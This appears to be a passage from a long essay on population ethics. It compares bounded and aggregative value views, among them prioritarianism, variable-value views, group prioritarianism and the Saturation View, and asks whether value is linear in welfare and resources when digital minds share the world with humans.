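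Bounded views also need a way to account for suffering and other bads. One way is to subtract the bads, *B*, from the goods, *G*, before applying the curve, so that *V* = *f*(*G* − *B*). Moorhouse and MacAskill call this joint aggregation. Separate aggregation, which they find more natural, applies the curve to each quantity on its own, so that in the symmetric case *V* = *f*(*G*) − *f*(*B*).

Choosing between joint and separate aggregation can reverse a ranking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to an outcome with 5 units of goods and no bads. With the curve above, the outcomes are worth 90 and about 83 under joint aggregation, so the larger one is better. Under separate aggregation, the larger outcome is worth about 41 (about 91 for its goods minus 50 for its bads), so the smaller one, still worth about 83, is better.

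For a large civilisation the difference is greater still. Suppose that one part in a thousand of what a civilisation produces is bad, and that this fraction stays the same as it spreads to more solar systems:

| Size in solar systems | Value with joint aggregation | Value with separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| 30 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 49.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 0.1 |

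If goods and bads are aggregated separately, the goods soon come close to their ceiling while the bads are still on the steep part of their curve, so further growth makes the outcome worse. Expansion can therefore matter a great deal despite the low ceiling, and a civilisation that fills the universe has to be almost free of bads to be good overall. Someone who applies a bounded view to what digital minds do with nearly all resources can't assume that those resources hardly matter.

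Joint aggregation is less demanding, but under it a tiny change in the balance of goods and bads can make a large difference to a future's value. A future with a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel out is no better than extinction by the joint formula. Adding one happy solar system raises its value to 50, halfway to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange.

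They also doubt that the disvalue of bads has any meaningful limit. If it did, a view that aggregates goods and bads separately could recommend adding a vast amount of suffering for a few more goods once the total disvalue was near that limit. Without a limit, a large enough quantity of bads would outweigh any quantity of goods, because the value of goods is capped. They still consider separate aggregation with no limit on disvalue perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view.

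### Each person's welfare

Prioritarians apply the curve to each person's welfare before adding anything up:

*V* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + …

On these views, *g* rises less and less steeply as welfare increases. If *g* is the square root, quadrupling a person's welfare from 100 units to 400 only doubles their contribution, from 10 units of value to 20, so the value claim is false.

Value can still be proportional to resources. In the invented example from the replication argument, a mind with *x* units of compute had √(*x* − 100) units of welfare, and the greatest total welfare from 20,000 units of compute was 1,000, spread over 100 minds. A prioritarian who values each mind's welfare at its square root would prefer about 150 smaller minds with 5.8 units of welfare each. Total welfare would fall to 866, but value would rise from 316 to about 360. With 40,000 units of compute, the prioritarian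 would create 300 of these minds, with a value of about 721. Value doubles along with compute because there are twice as many minds, each with the same welfare as before.

The diminishing returns that prioritarians believe in affect how large the best minds are and how welfare should be spread among them, but they don't reduce the value of creating more minds of the best kind. If the population were fixed, extra resources could only raise the welfare of existing minds, and prioritarians would value each further unit of welfare less.

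The main motive is fairness. Most people think it matters more to relieve someone in misery than to give an equal benefit to someone who is already flourishing, even after allowing for money doing more for the poor. Prioritarians accept that an equal benefit is, by definition, just as good for the person who flourishes, but they deny that a benefit's moral importance depends only on its size. How much they discount a benefit depends only on the recipient's level of welfare, so the view is separable and avoids the Egyptology objection.

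Prioritarianism faces a harder problem when the number of people can vary. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, 100 units of welfare in one life are worth 10, while the same 100 units spread evenly over a hundred barely happy lives are worth 100. Total utilitarians are indifferent between these outcomes, but these prioritarians consider the hundred lives ten times better. They can avoid this by subtracting a constant for each life, which amounts to a critical level. With a critical level of 4, the constant is √4 = 2, so each barely happy life is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the single excellent life is worth 10 − 2 = 8. But then creating a barely happy person makes the world worse, even if it harms nobody.

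### The number of people

When the number of people is fixed, all utilitarians want to promote the sum of their welfare, as the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* explains. They disagree once actions affect how many people there are. In the 1980s the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed views on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows. A simple version of these variable-value views multiplies average welfare, *A*, by a function of the number of people, *n*:

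*V* = *A* × *f*(*n*)

Suppose that *f*(*n*) = 100*n*/(*n* + 100) and that everyone has 10 units of welfare. One person is worth about 9.9, a hundred people are worth 500, and nine hundred are worth 900. The value never reaches 1,000, however many people there are. But doubling everyone's welfare doubles the value at any population size, so returns diminish with the number of people but not with individual welfare.

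For a small population, *f*(*n*) is close to *n*, and the view resembles total utilitarianism. For a very large one, *f*(*n*) barely changes, so raising the average is almost the only way to improve things. Average utilitarianism is the limiting case, where *f* is constant from the first person onwards. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people each have 1 unit of welfare, and someone can either raise them all to 2 units or create new people with 1.5 units each. A total utilitarian prefers to create the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people, however many new people there could be, because adding them would leave the average below 1.5.

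Variable-value views appeal to people largely because they avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives there is some better population in which every life is barely worth living. In the example above, people with 0.1 units of welfare each could never be worth more than 10 in total, however many there are, whereas a hundred people with 10 units each are worth 500. According to Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, formal arguments have proven that no view can avoid the conclusion without rejecting some other principle.

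Averaging also has a serious problem. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people who have 10 units of welfare each. Adding one person whose life is not worth living, at −1, lowers the average to 9. Adding two people whose lives are worth living, at 1 each, lowers it to 8.5, so an average utilitarian prefers to add the miserable person. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The variable-value formula above gives the sensible answer for a population of ten, because at that size it still gives weight to the number of people. With ten thousand people at 10 units each, it also ranks adding the miserable person higher.

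The Egyptology objection applies here as well, since the average includes everyone. In 2023, the philosopher Kalle Grill tried to avoid it by averaging only within birth cohorts, such as everyone born in the same year, and adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that unrelated contemporaries can be as irrelevant as ancient Egyptians. If animals count, for example, parents might have a reason to avoid having a happy child in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the child would raise the average of a smaller cohort by more.

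Tarsney and colleagues also show that Grill's formula can rank a change that harms everyone as an improvement. In one period two people have 21 and 31 units of welfare, and in the next a single person has 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 units is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The total rises even though the same three people exist and each is worse off. Tarsney and colleagues say the mistake is to treat cohorts as if they had interests separate from those of the people in them.

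### Each group

Some groups may have a better claim to moral importance than a birth cohort. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks how someone who cares only about welfare could object to replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries. Swapping one happy human for ten digital minds, each with a hundred times the human's welfare, multiplies total welfare by a thousand and raises average welfare. A prioritarian who values each life at the square root of its welfare still considers the replacements a hundred times as valuable as the human. On each of these views, every such swap is an improvement, even if the swaps continue until no humans remain.

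Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian curve to groups:

*V* = *g*(*W*ₕ) + *g*(*W*ₛ)

*W*ₕ is the total welfare of humans and *W*ₛ that of super-beneficiaries. If *g* is the square root, and humans have 100 units of welfare and super-beneficiaries have 1,000,000, another 10 units add about 0.49 to the value if they go to humans but only 0.005 if they go to super-beneficiaries. Doubling the super-beneficiaries' welfare multiplies their contribution by only about 1.4, even if all the extra welfare comes from new minds. Group prioritarianism therefore has diminishing returns when new minds are added, while ordinary prioritarianism does not, and humans keep some share of the resources.

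Hong supports the idea with examples that don't involve computers. In one, a nature reserve would let a hundred polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give a thousand humans 1 unit each and leave no polar bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would think it the worse choice. In another, a historically oppressed group has caught up with its oppressors, yet still seems to have some claim on them. Hong acknowledges that these judgments have other explanations, such as the value of biodiversity or the demands of justice, but wants to show that someone who cares only about welfare can accommodate them too.

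The view's implications then depend on what counts as a group. If each person is a group of one, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it depends only on total welfare and so ranks outcomes just as total utilitarianism does. Hong suggests looking for features that help to explain large differences in welfare, but also thinks we should partly decide which groups count by asking which distributions seem better. The view is therefore hard to use as independent evidence that humans deserve a share, since the judgment that they do helps to determine the groups. Hong doesn't claim that it is independent evidence, and takes it as a fixed point that replacing humanity would be wrong.

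Counting welfare by group also creates an incentive to divide people. If a group's value is the square root of its welfare, one group with 1,000 units of welfare is worth about 32, but two groups with 500 each are worth about 45 together. Hong points out that a society could then seem to improve itself by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To prevent this, Hong holds that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable. But then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either, and a world of humans alone is neither better nor worse than a world that humans share with super-beneficiaries.

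This restriction does not help if the same groups exist in both outcomes and people move between them. Suppose one group has two members with 50 units of welfare each and another has one member with 16. The value is √100 + √16 = 14. If someone moves from the larger group to the smaller one and everyone loses one unit of welfare, the groups have totals of 49 and 64, and the value rises to 7 + 8 = 15. All three people are worse off, but the formula ranks the outcome higher, just as Grill's did. Hong could reply that humans and super-beneficiaries will rarely change places, but some groups in Hong's examples are less fixed.

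Hong spends longer on a different difficulty, which is that an enormous group of people whose lives are barely worth living can have more total welfare than a handful of contented royals. Group prioritarianism may then imply that creating one more royal with a mediocre life is better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger group. Hong offers two replies. One is to use a variable-value formula within each group, so that a large number of lives barely worth living would not make the group count as well off. The other is to accept the result, on the grounds that humans are themselves a small and fortunate group compared with insects.

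### Each type of experience

Hurka opened his paper with a remark from Thomas Aquinas that an angel may be better than a stone without two angels being better than an angel and a stone. MacAskill and Tarsney have tried to turn that kind of thought into a general theory, which MacAskill set out in a draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future.)

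The draft starts with a future civilisation that runs many copies of its most efficient digital mind, as the replication argument describes. MacAskill accepts that the copies have welfare but thinks a world of identical lives would be worse than a world of the same size with many different excellent lives.

His preference for the varied world is incompatible with most theories. Raising everyone in that world to the welfare level of its happiest inhabitant is better for some people and worse for nobody, so it seems to be an improvement. The resulting world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as a world of identical copies of that inhabitant. If only those numbers matter, the two are equally good, so the world of copies must be better than the original varied one. Anyone who prefers variety has to reject one of these two steps.

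MacAskill supports the value of variety by arguing that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He also notes that Michelangelo's original *David* seems to have a value that its replicas lack.

The Saturation View measures variety by placing every possible type of experience on a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type includes features such as its emotional quality, complexity and content, but not its level of welfare. Each experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, to its own point on the landscape and to nearby points. A concave curve, φ, then converts the intensity at each point into illumination, which has a maximum. Positive and negative welfare go through this process separately, and the value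 of the world is the total positive illumination minus the total negative illumination:

*V* = sum over all points of [φ(*I*⁺) − φ(*I*⁻)]

*I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the positive and negative intensity at a point. (The full theory uses an integral and lets some regions of the landscape hold more value than others.)

The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid of types. Experiences in the middle square have almost no welfare and affect only that square. Every other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the squares that touch it, including diagonally. The curve is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

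Suppose two experiences of a corner type, red, have 3 and 5 units of welfare. Together, their 8 units add 2 units of intensity to each of four squares. An experience of the neighbouring edge type, purple, has 6 units of welfare and adds 1 unit of intensity to each of six squares, including red's four. Four squares then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so the positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A bad experience at another corner, turquoise, has −4 units of welfare. It adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four squares, for a negative illumination of 2. The value of this world is 4 − 2 = 2.

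On the same grid, 60 units of welfare from a single edge type are worth about 5.5. Another 60 units of the same type raise the value only to about 5.7, and no amount could raise it to 6, since the type never lights more than six squares. If the second 60 units come from the type on the opposite edge instead, total welfare is the same but the value is about 8.3.

These rapidly diminishing returns come from the grid being tiny. The default assumption in the full theory is that value stays roughly linear in welfare until there are very many near-duplicates. MacAskill suggests that reaching half the maximum value in one region might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. The curve could also be almost straight for much of its length. With φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10), value at half its maximum is still within about one part in ten thousand of exact proportionality.

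The draft also assumes that each experience affects only a minute part of the landscape. The values of populations that affect different parts add up, so ancient Egyptians matter to a decision today only if their experiences were similar to those the decision would create. This is a much smaller departure from separability than averaging requires. MacAskill thinks even this departure is reasonable. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new.

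For a similar reason, the view differs from Unification, on which an exact copy of a happy mind adds nothing, but a copy that sees one object in a different shade counts in full. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026), MacAskill rejects both results. On his view, the exact copy and the slightly altered one each add almost as much as the original, and both add less once there are enormous numbers of similar minds.

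The view can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion too, but it must also assume that barely positive experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely positive forms. He also openly counts the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to make the assumption. A critic may reasonably object that he has then shaped the landscape partly to get the answers he wanted.

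Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who commented on the draft, objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anyone. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life gives some moments less than the best possible experience, and those moments have no legitimate complaint. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the people in the varied world have no legitimate complaint either. This second reply will persuade only someone willing to treat all lives as if they were parts of one life. A person with varied experiences lives through all of them, but nobody lives through all the experiences in a universe of strangers.

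The objection is more serious for suffering. A torture victim suffers just as much if a trillion others have suffered in the same way, but on the default version of the view, the victim's suffering could make the world almost no worse. The draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against the view. If the world already contained enough similar suffering, then on this view, adding any amount more together with one barely happy life could make the world better.

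MacAskill replies in the draft that anyone who combines a limit on badness with maximising expected value faces something equally hard to accept. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. Such a person could approve of a plan that creates one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. He also thinks that extra suffering would count for almost nothing only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, where intuitions may be unreliable. This makes the problem rarer, but when it does arise, another victim's suffering still counts for almost nothing.

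MacAskill's May responses address a related complaint, that a variety of tortures seems no worse than the same torture repeated. He has mixed intuitions about this, and suggests that the view could treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety would make no difference to how bad they were. But if the curve for bads still levelled off, extra suffering could still add almost no badness. This would be true even of a completely new kind of torture, because all suffering would count towards the same limit.

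The remaining option is to let the badness of suffering grow without limit while the value of good experiences levels off, so that every victim counts in full. MacAskill resists this because enough lives that are only just not worth living could outweigh any utopia, and a tiny chance of vast suffering could dominate every decision. He and Moorhouse nevertheless judged it the least implausible of the bounded views. Someone who thinks that the trillionth torture is as bad as the first has a strong reason to accept it.

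## Does a large universe make value linear after all?

Someone can believe that extra welfare adds less and less value and still have a reason to act as if every unit added the same amount. The argument has three premises:

- Value depends on all the welfare in the universe, and rises along a smooth curve as that welfare increases.
- The universe holds vastly more welfare than our civilisation can affect.
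- A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

If all three are true, our civilisation can move the universe only a short way along the curve, and each unit of welfare that it adds is worth nearly as much as the one before. Let *B* be the background welfare that exists whatever we do, and *x* the welfare that we add. Then

*f*(*B* + *x*) − *f*(*B*) ≈ *f*′(*B*) × *x*,

where *f*′(*B*) is the slope of the curve at *B*. The slope may be minute, but it multiplies the value of every option equally, so it makes no difference to which option is best.

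Suppose, for example, that value is the natural logarithm of total welfare, which rises ever more slowly:

| Background welfare | Value of adding 1 unit | Value of adding 2 units | Second unit compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.398 | 3.045 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01980 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 99.9999% |

A person who values welfare this way would choose one unit for certain over a 60% chance of two if the background were 0.1. If the background were a million, they would take the gamble, as a total utilitarian would.

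Hubinger's informal version of the argument counts happy humans. He gets the large background from the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches into many worlds. He considers that interpretation settled, which many physicists would dispute, but the argument would work with any sufficiently big multiverse. Someone could avoid the conclusion by caring about the number of happy humans per universe, but Hubinger thinks that is as strange as caring about the number per acre. He sets aside the possibility that the total is infinite.

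Carl Shulman had already made a similar point without a multiverse, in *Population ethics and inaccessible* (2014). Past hominids, and especially past animals, greatly outnumber the present generation, and nobody can change how their lives went. Shulman concluded that average views and views with diminishing value therefore give overwhelming weight to large future populations, as total utilitarianism does.

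### Averages in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas turned this line of thought into theorems. They define the background population in a choice by the number of lives at each level of welfare that will exist whichever option someone takes. They prove that, as this population grows, many views on which the value of a life depends on other lives come to agree with additive views, on which value is a sum with one term for each life. The two kinds of view eventually rank two options the same way whenever the additive view ranks one higher, and they eventually agree on the relative sizes of differences in value, which matter for gambles.

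Their result for average utilitarianism is that it comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level at the average welfare of the background. To see why, suppose the background contains *N* people with an average welfare of *c*, and someone adds *n* people with a total welfare of *S*. The average changes by

(*Nc* + *S*)/(*N* + *n*) − *c* = (*S* − *nc*)/(*N* + *n*).

The numerator of the last fraction, *S* − *nc*, is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to the new people. If the background population is far larger than any population someone could add, the denominator is close to *N* for every option, so an average utilitarian ranks the options by *S* − *nc*.

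In the earlier example, an average utilitarian preferred raising ten billion people from 1 unit of welfare to 2 over creating any number of new people with 1.5 units each. Now add 30 billion background lives with an average welfare of zero. Creating ten billion new people then gives the same average as raising the existing ones, 0.5, and with any larger background the average utilitarian prefers creating the ten billion. With 10¹⁷ background lives, the average utilitarian starts to prefer creation at about 6.7 billion new people, as a total utilitarian does.

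This is not quite the value claim, which critical-level utilitarians reject. If the background average is 10, for example, adding a trillion digital minds with 5 units of welfare each would make the world worse. The difference disappears only if the background average is close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas think it probably is, and perhaps slightly below zero, if the background consists mainly of small animals that die young. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, they think the average could be very high, very low or anything in between.

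Variable-value views come to agree with the same critical-level view. Views that subtract a penalty for inequality also become additive, and in the cases Tarsney and Thomas work out in detail, they become prioritarian. A large background practically fixes the overall distribution of welfare, so the inequality that a new life adds depends only on its own welfare.

They found one exception, a view that gives most weight to the worst-off person and multiplies the weight by a constant fraction at each step up the ranking. On this view, if enough background people have 100 units, adding two people with 99 units is better than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000. The person with 1,000 ranks so high that the 900 units above the background level count for almost nothing.

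A large background also removes much of the appeal of averaging. If the background average is zero, adding enough people with 0.1 units of welfare each is better than adding any given number with 10 units each. This closely resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, which averaging was meant to avoid. If the background average is positive, adding enough barely happy people is worse than adding a given number of miserable ones.

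### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that a hundred billion were alive at any time and that a tenth died each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. If each mammal is weighted by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the background population is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

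To show what difference this makes, they ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe less likely. Ten billion people are alive with 1 unit of welfare each, and 10¹⁷ future people with 2 units each will exist only if humanity avoids the catastrophe, which has a 50% chance of happening. The background average is zero. For an average utilitarian, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth the following sacrifice:

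| Background lives | Sacrifice per living person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 units |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 units |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 units |

A critical-level utilitarian would give up 0.02 units in every row. An average utilitarian agrees only in the last row, where the background is much larger than the whole future population.

Digital minds make that condition much harder to meet. Bostrom has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support about 10⁵² lives of a hundred subjective years each, and all the animals in Earth's past are negligible by comparison. The argument then depends on life elsewhere. The universe seems to be at least a hundred times as large as the part that anyone from Earth could reach, so if civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should be beyond our influence. A background a hundred times our own contribution would make the logarithm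 nearly linear over the range we can affect. However, Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

The theorems carry over to gambles if a large background is *certain*, but it isn't enough for those civilisations to be likely. Suppose someone with the logarithmic curve thinks there is a 99% chance that the background is a million units and a 1% chance that it is 0.1. Adding one unit then has an expected value of about 0.024, and adding two has about 0.030. Almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance, and the second unit is once again worth only 27% as much as the first. This person thinks welfare matters far more where there is little of it, so a small chance of a nearly empty universe brings back the diminishing returns.

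### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the large-universe argument against the hope that a ceiling on value would make a modest future good enough. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then total value is practically linear over the range that humanity could affect, and a modest civilisation would still miss almost all of the value it could have added.

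Their argument leaves open whether good and bad lives count at the same rate. On the bounded view they find least implausible, only the value of good things has a ceiling. In a universe already full of happy lives, one more happy life would add almost no value, while one more miserable life would count in full. The value claim would then be false, even though value could be nearly linear in happiness and exactly linear in suffering.

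### Valuing only the difference we make

Someone who wants a low ceiling on value can apply the curve to the difference our civilisation makes instead of to the universe's total. Whatever happens elsewhere then cancels out, so it cannot make value linear.

To support their charge that such views violate stochastic dominance, Moorhouse and MacAskill refer to an example in Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*. Someone is about to flip a fair coin, and an agent must choose an option beforehand. With a bonus of one unit, and with names for the options, the example is:

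| Option | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneven | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Steady and Uneven both guarantee an outcome of at least 10, and both give an even chance of at least 20. Only Uneven can reach 21, so it stochastically dominates Steady. But if the agent's utility is the square root of the difference it makes, Steady has an expected utility of about 3.2 and Uneven about 2.3. The agent chooses Steady because it guarantees a difference, even though Uneven gives the world better prospects.

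Greaves and colleagues also show how two such agents can do worse together. Each can either save two lives for certain at a small cost, or take a risk that saves four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risks will succeed. Both agents choose the safe option, but if both took the risk, they would certainly save four lives without the cost. Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences are not purely benevolent, but don't call them immoral. They also note that an agent who maximises the expected difference avoids the problem. However, that agent has no diminishing returns, so this doesn't help someone who wants a ceiling.

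A forum post, *Better difference-making views*, suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes go with heads and which with tails. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, Steady gives 10 and 20, and Uneven gives 10 and 21. Compared with doing nothing, Steady makes differences of 10 and 10, while Uneven makes differences of 10 and 11, so the agent correctly prefers Uneven.

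This repair may make comparing sorted lists too much like total utilitarianism. Suppose the amount of welfare elsewhere is uncertain over a range far wider than anything we could add, and doesn't depend on how our gamble turns out. Taking the gamble then raises almost every point in the sorted list by about the same amount, the gamble's average result, so someone who compares sorted lists would rank gambles by expected welfare, much as a total utilitarian does.

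A related proposal is to count only lives in one's causal future, which one's choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that a reason to do good is a reason to improve the whole world, and that average utilitarians who count only these lives can frustrate each other's aims. In their example, an earlier agent creates either someone with 0 units of welfare, who will die before a later agent chooses, or someone with −1, who will still be alive then. The later agent then creates either three people with 5 units each or one person with 6.

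If the earlier agent creates the person with 0, the later agent ignores that life and creates the single person with 6, so the average for the earlier agent is 3. If the earlier agent creates the miserable person instead, the later agent creates the three people to dilute the misery, and the average is 3.5. So the earlier agent creates the miserable person, although both agents would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with 5 to this outcome.

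### Variety, correlated choices and other curves

One can also accept that the whole universe matters but deny that our effect on it resembles a short stretch of a smooth curve. For example, one might value variety within our own region. As people settle more stars, new lives become more likely to resemble existing lives nearby, so they might add less value however many people live elsewhere.

Hubinger doesn't see why variety should matter more within one branch of the multiverse than across all of them. If anything, he thinks a concern for variety favours putting happy people in one place, where it is easier to ensure they all differ, so local value might rise faster than the number of people. But some people would treat a copy elsewhere in space differently from a copy in another branch. They would hardly mind if one of two identical Earths in our galaxy vanished, but would mind very much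 if a quantum coin toss decided whether our only Earth vanished.

The Saturation View avoids this dispute by counting variety across the whole universe, but it still would not value every unit of welfare equally. Over a limited range, the value of each type of experience would rise almost linearly with its quantity, steeply for types that are rare everywhere and very slowly for types that are already common.

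Our choices might also be evidence of what similar civilisations will do. If ten million civilisations make the same choice as ours for the same reasons, then choosing to add two units instead of one effectively adds twenty million instead of ten million. With a background of a million, the logarithm gives values of 2.398 and 3.045, the same as in the earlier case of one civilisation with a background of 0.1. Hubinger considers this correlation the main way his argument could fail, but he thinks it doesn't change the conclusion much, because the multiverse is so large and choices on very different versions of Earth are so weakly correlated.

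Whether the gambles are independent also matters. If each civilisation bets on its own quantum coin, about half of them win and the total value hardly varies, but if they all bet that a particular theory of consciousness is true, they all win or all lose.

The curve might have a kink, where its slope suddenly drops, for instance if extra welfare matters less once the universe contains a certain amount. The value of our contribution would not be linear if the stretch of the curve it covers included the kink, but a short stretch of a long curve is unlikely to include any particular point. If the curve is flat after the kink and the universe has already passed it, value is linear in our contribution only because each extra unit adds zero value.

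Even a smooth curve can bend sharply over a stretch that is tiny compared with the background. With *f*(*T*) = 1 − *e*^(−*T*), which has a ceiling of 1, the second unit added is worth 37% as much as the first whether the background is 0.1 or a million. The curve is nearly straight only over stretches much shorter than one unit. So Moorhouse and MacAskill are too quick to infer that value is nearly linear just because humanity's contribution is proportionally tiny.

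This curve has some appeal because it makes a fixed background irrelevant to our choices without violating stochastic dominance. Its great drawback is that it falls more and more steeply as total welfare decreases. A one-in-a-thousand risk of adding ten units of suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness the gamble might otherwise produce.

### From welfare back to compute

Even if every premise is true, the large-universe argument supports only the value claim. Welfare on distant planets may affect how much another unit of welfare here is worth, but it cannot increase how much welfare a computer here produces. If a law limits the number of digital minds, and their total welfare rises only with the square root of compute, then value also rises only with the square root of compute, even if there is a vast amount of welfare elsewhere.

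Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a conclusion about resources, so they need a further premise about what resources can produce. They acknowledge that a larger civilisation might get more value from each unit of resources through specialisation and trade, but assume that these gains level off at large enough scales, where the universe is much the same everywhere. The replication argument supports that assumption if builders are free to create more minds.

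## How much humans gain from more resources

Total digital welfare can keep rising with compute if builders keep adding minds. The estimate that policy C is at least 90% as desirable to humans as policy A holds only if humans' gains from more resources level off.

Shulman and Bostrom support the estimate only by pointing to the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic working for the consultancy Arb Research objects that they don't explain how the percentage follows from the wealth. The critic presumes they mean that extra resources do little for people who already have a very high standard of living.

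Diminishing returns alone would not support the estimate. If a person's benefit is the square root of their resources, cutting those resources ten-thousandfold leaves 1% of the benefit. On any curve with a constant elasticity, the percentage left after a given proportional cut does not depend on how wealthy the person was to begin with. Great wealth supports the estimate only if the elasticity falls towards zero as people get richer, as it does on a logarithmic curve or a curve with a ceiling.

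Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives figures that suggest how much wealth might be involved. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced computers might get 10⁴² operations per second out of each, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. If ten billion people divided all of this equally, each could run 10²⁸ human brains. Policy C would leave each of them enough for 10²⁴. Measuring a person's resources, *r*, in brains, the possibilities include these:

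| Benefit to each person | Policy C compared with policy A |
|---|---|
| Proportional to *r* | 0.01% |
| Square root of *r* | 1% |
| Logarithm of *r* | 86% |
| *r*/(*r* + 1,000,000), which has a ceiling of 1 | Over 99.99% |

The human estimate is roughly right for the logarithm, if a person with just enough resources to run one brain is assigned zero welfare. It is too cautious for the curve with a ceiling and badly wrong for the other two curves. Its accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve at levels of wealth that nobody has ever had.

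Shulman and Bostrom present the three policies as ways of dividing resources, and nothing suggests that the total differs between them. If policy A meant doing without the work of digital minds, one could reach the estimate without assuming diminishing returns, because total wealth under A might be so much smaller that 0.01% of the larger total would match it.

### Evidence from the rich

Bostrom observes that people today gain much less from further resources once they have met their basic needs. Bill Gates does not seem to be dramatically better off than many people with far less money.

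In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the hope that very rich people who have satisfied their selfish wants will spend the rest of their money on doing good. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, but they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that people would not give away a much larger fraction even if they were vastly richer, especially once technology offers more ways to spend money on oneself.

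The figures are rough. According to the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*, people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. The total for billionaires assumes they give in proportion to their wealth. The notes also suggest that giving could be 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they probably reinvest most of their income. If so, they spend between $50 billion and $200 billion a year on themselves, which is at most a quarter of their income.

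That rich people give away little of their wealth is hardly evidence that their self-interested gains from more of it stay high. They may give little because they care little about strangers, even if another yacht would do nothing for them. Some of the money they reinvest may buy control or prestige, and some may go to heirs or charities later. If anything, their modest consumption fits gains that level off, at least for the goods that money can buy now.

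The ceiling that economists observe on the utility people get from consumption may be due to the goods available and not to human beings, so new goods could raise it. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines that the Golden Horde, a successor state of Genghis Khan's empire, had only one consumption good, horses. Its economists would probably have found that utility rises towards a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. To exclude the pleasure of outranking others, Trammell supposes that everyone in the Horde gets a million times as many horses.

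In Trammell's model, each kind of good can provide only a limited amount of utility, and having more of one cannot make up for lacking another. In one version, a person who spends *C* evenly on *N* kinds of goods has a utility of *N* − *N*²/*C*. Spending 100 units on one kind gives a utility of 0.99, while spreading them evenly over ten kinds gives 9. A double-sized loaf of bread would not count as a new kind, since people could already buy two loaves.

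New goods don't necessarily undermine the human estimate, because humans could buy them under policy C too. In this version of the model, policy C is about 90% as good as policy A if it gives each person ten units to spend on each kind of good. The estimate fails only if there are so many new goods, or they cost so much, that a ten-thousandth of all resources isn't enough to buy them.

### Gains that might not level off

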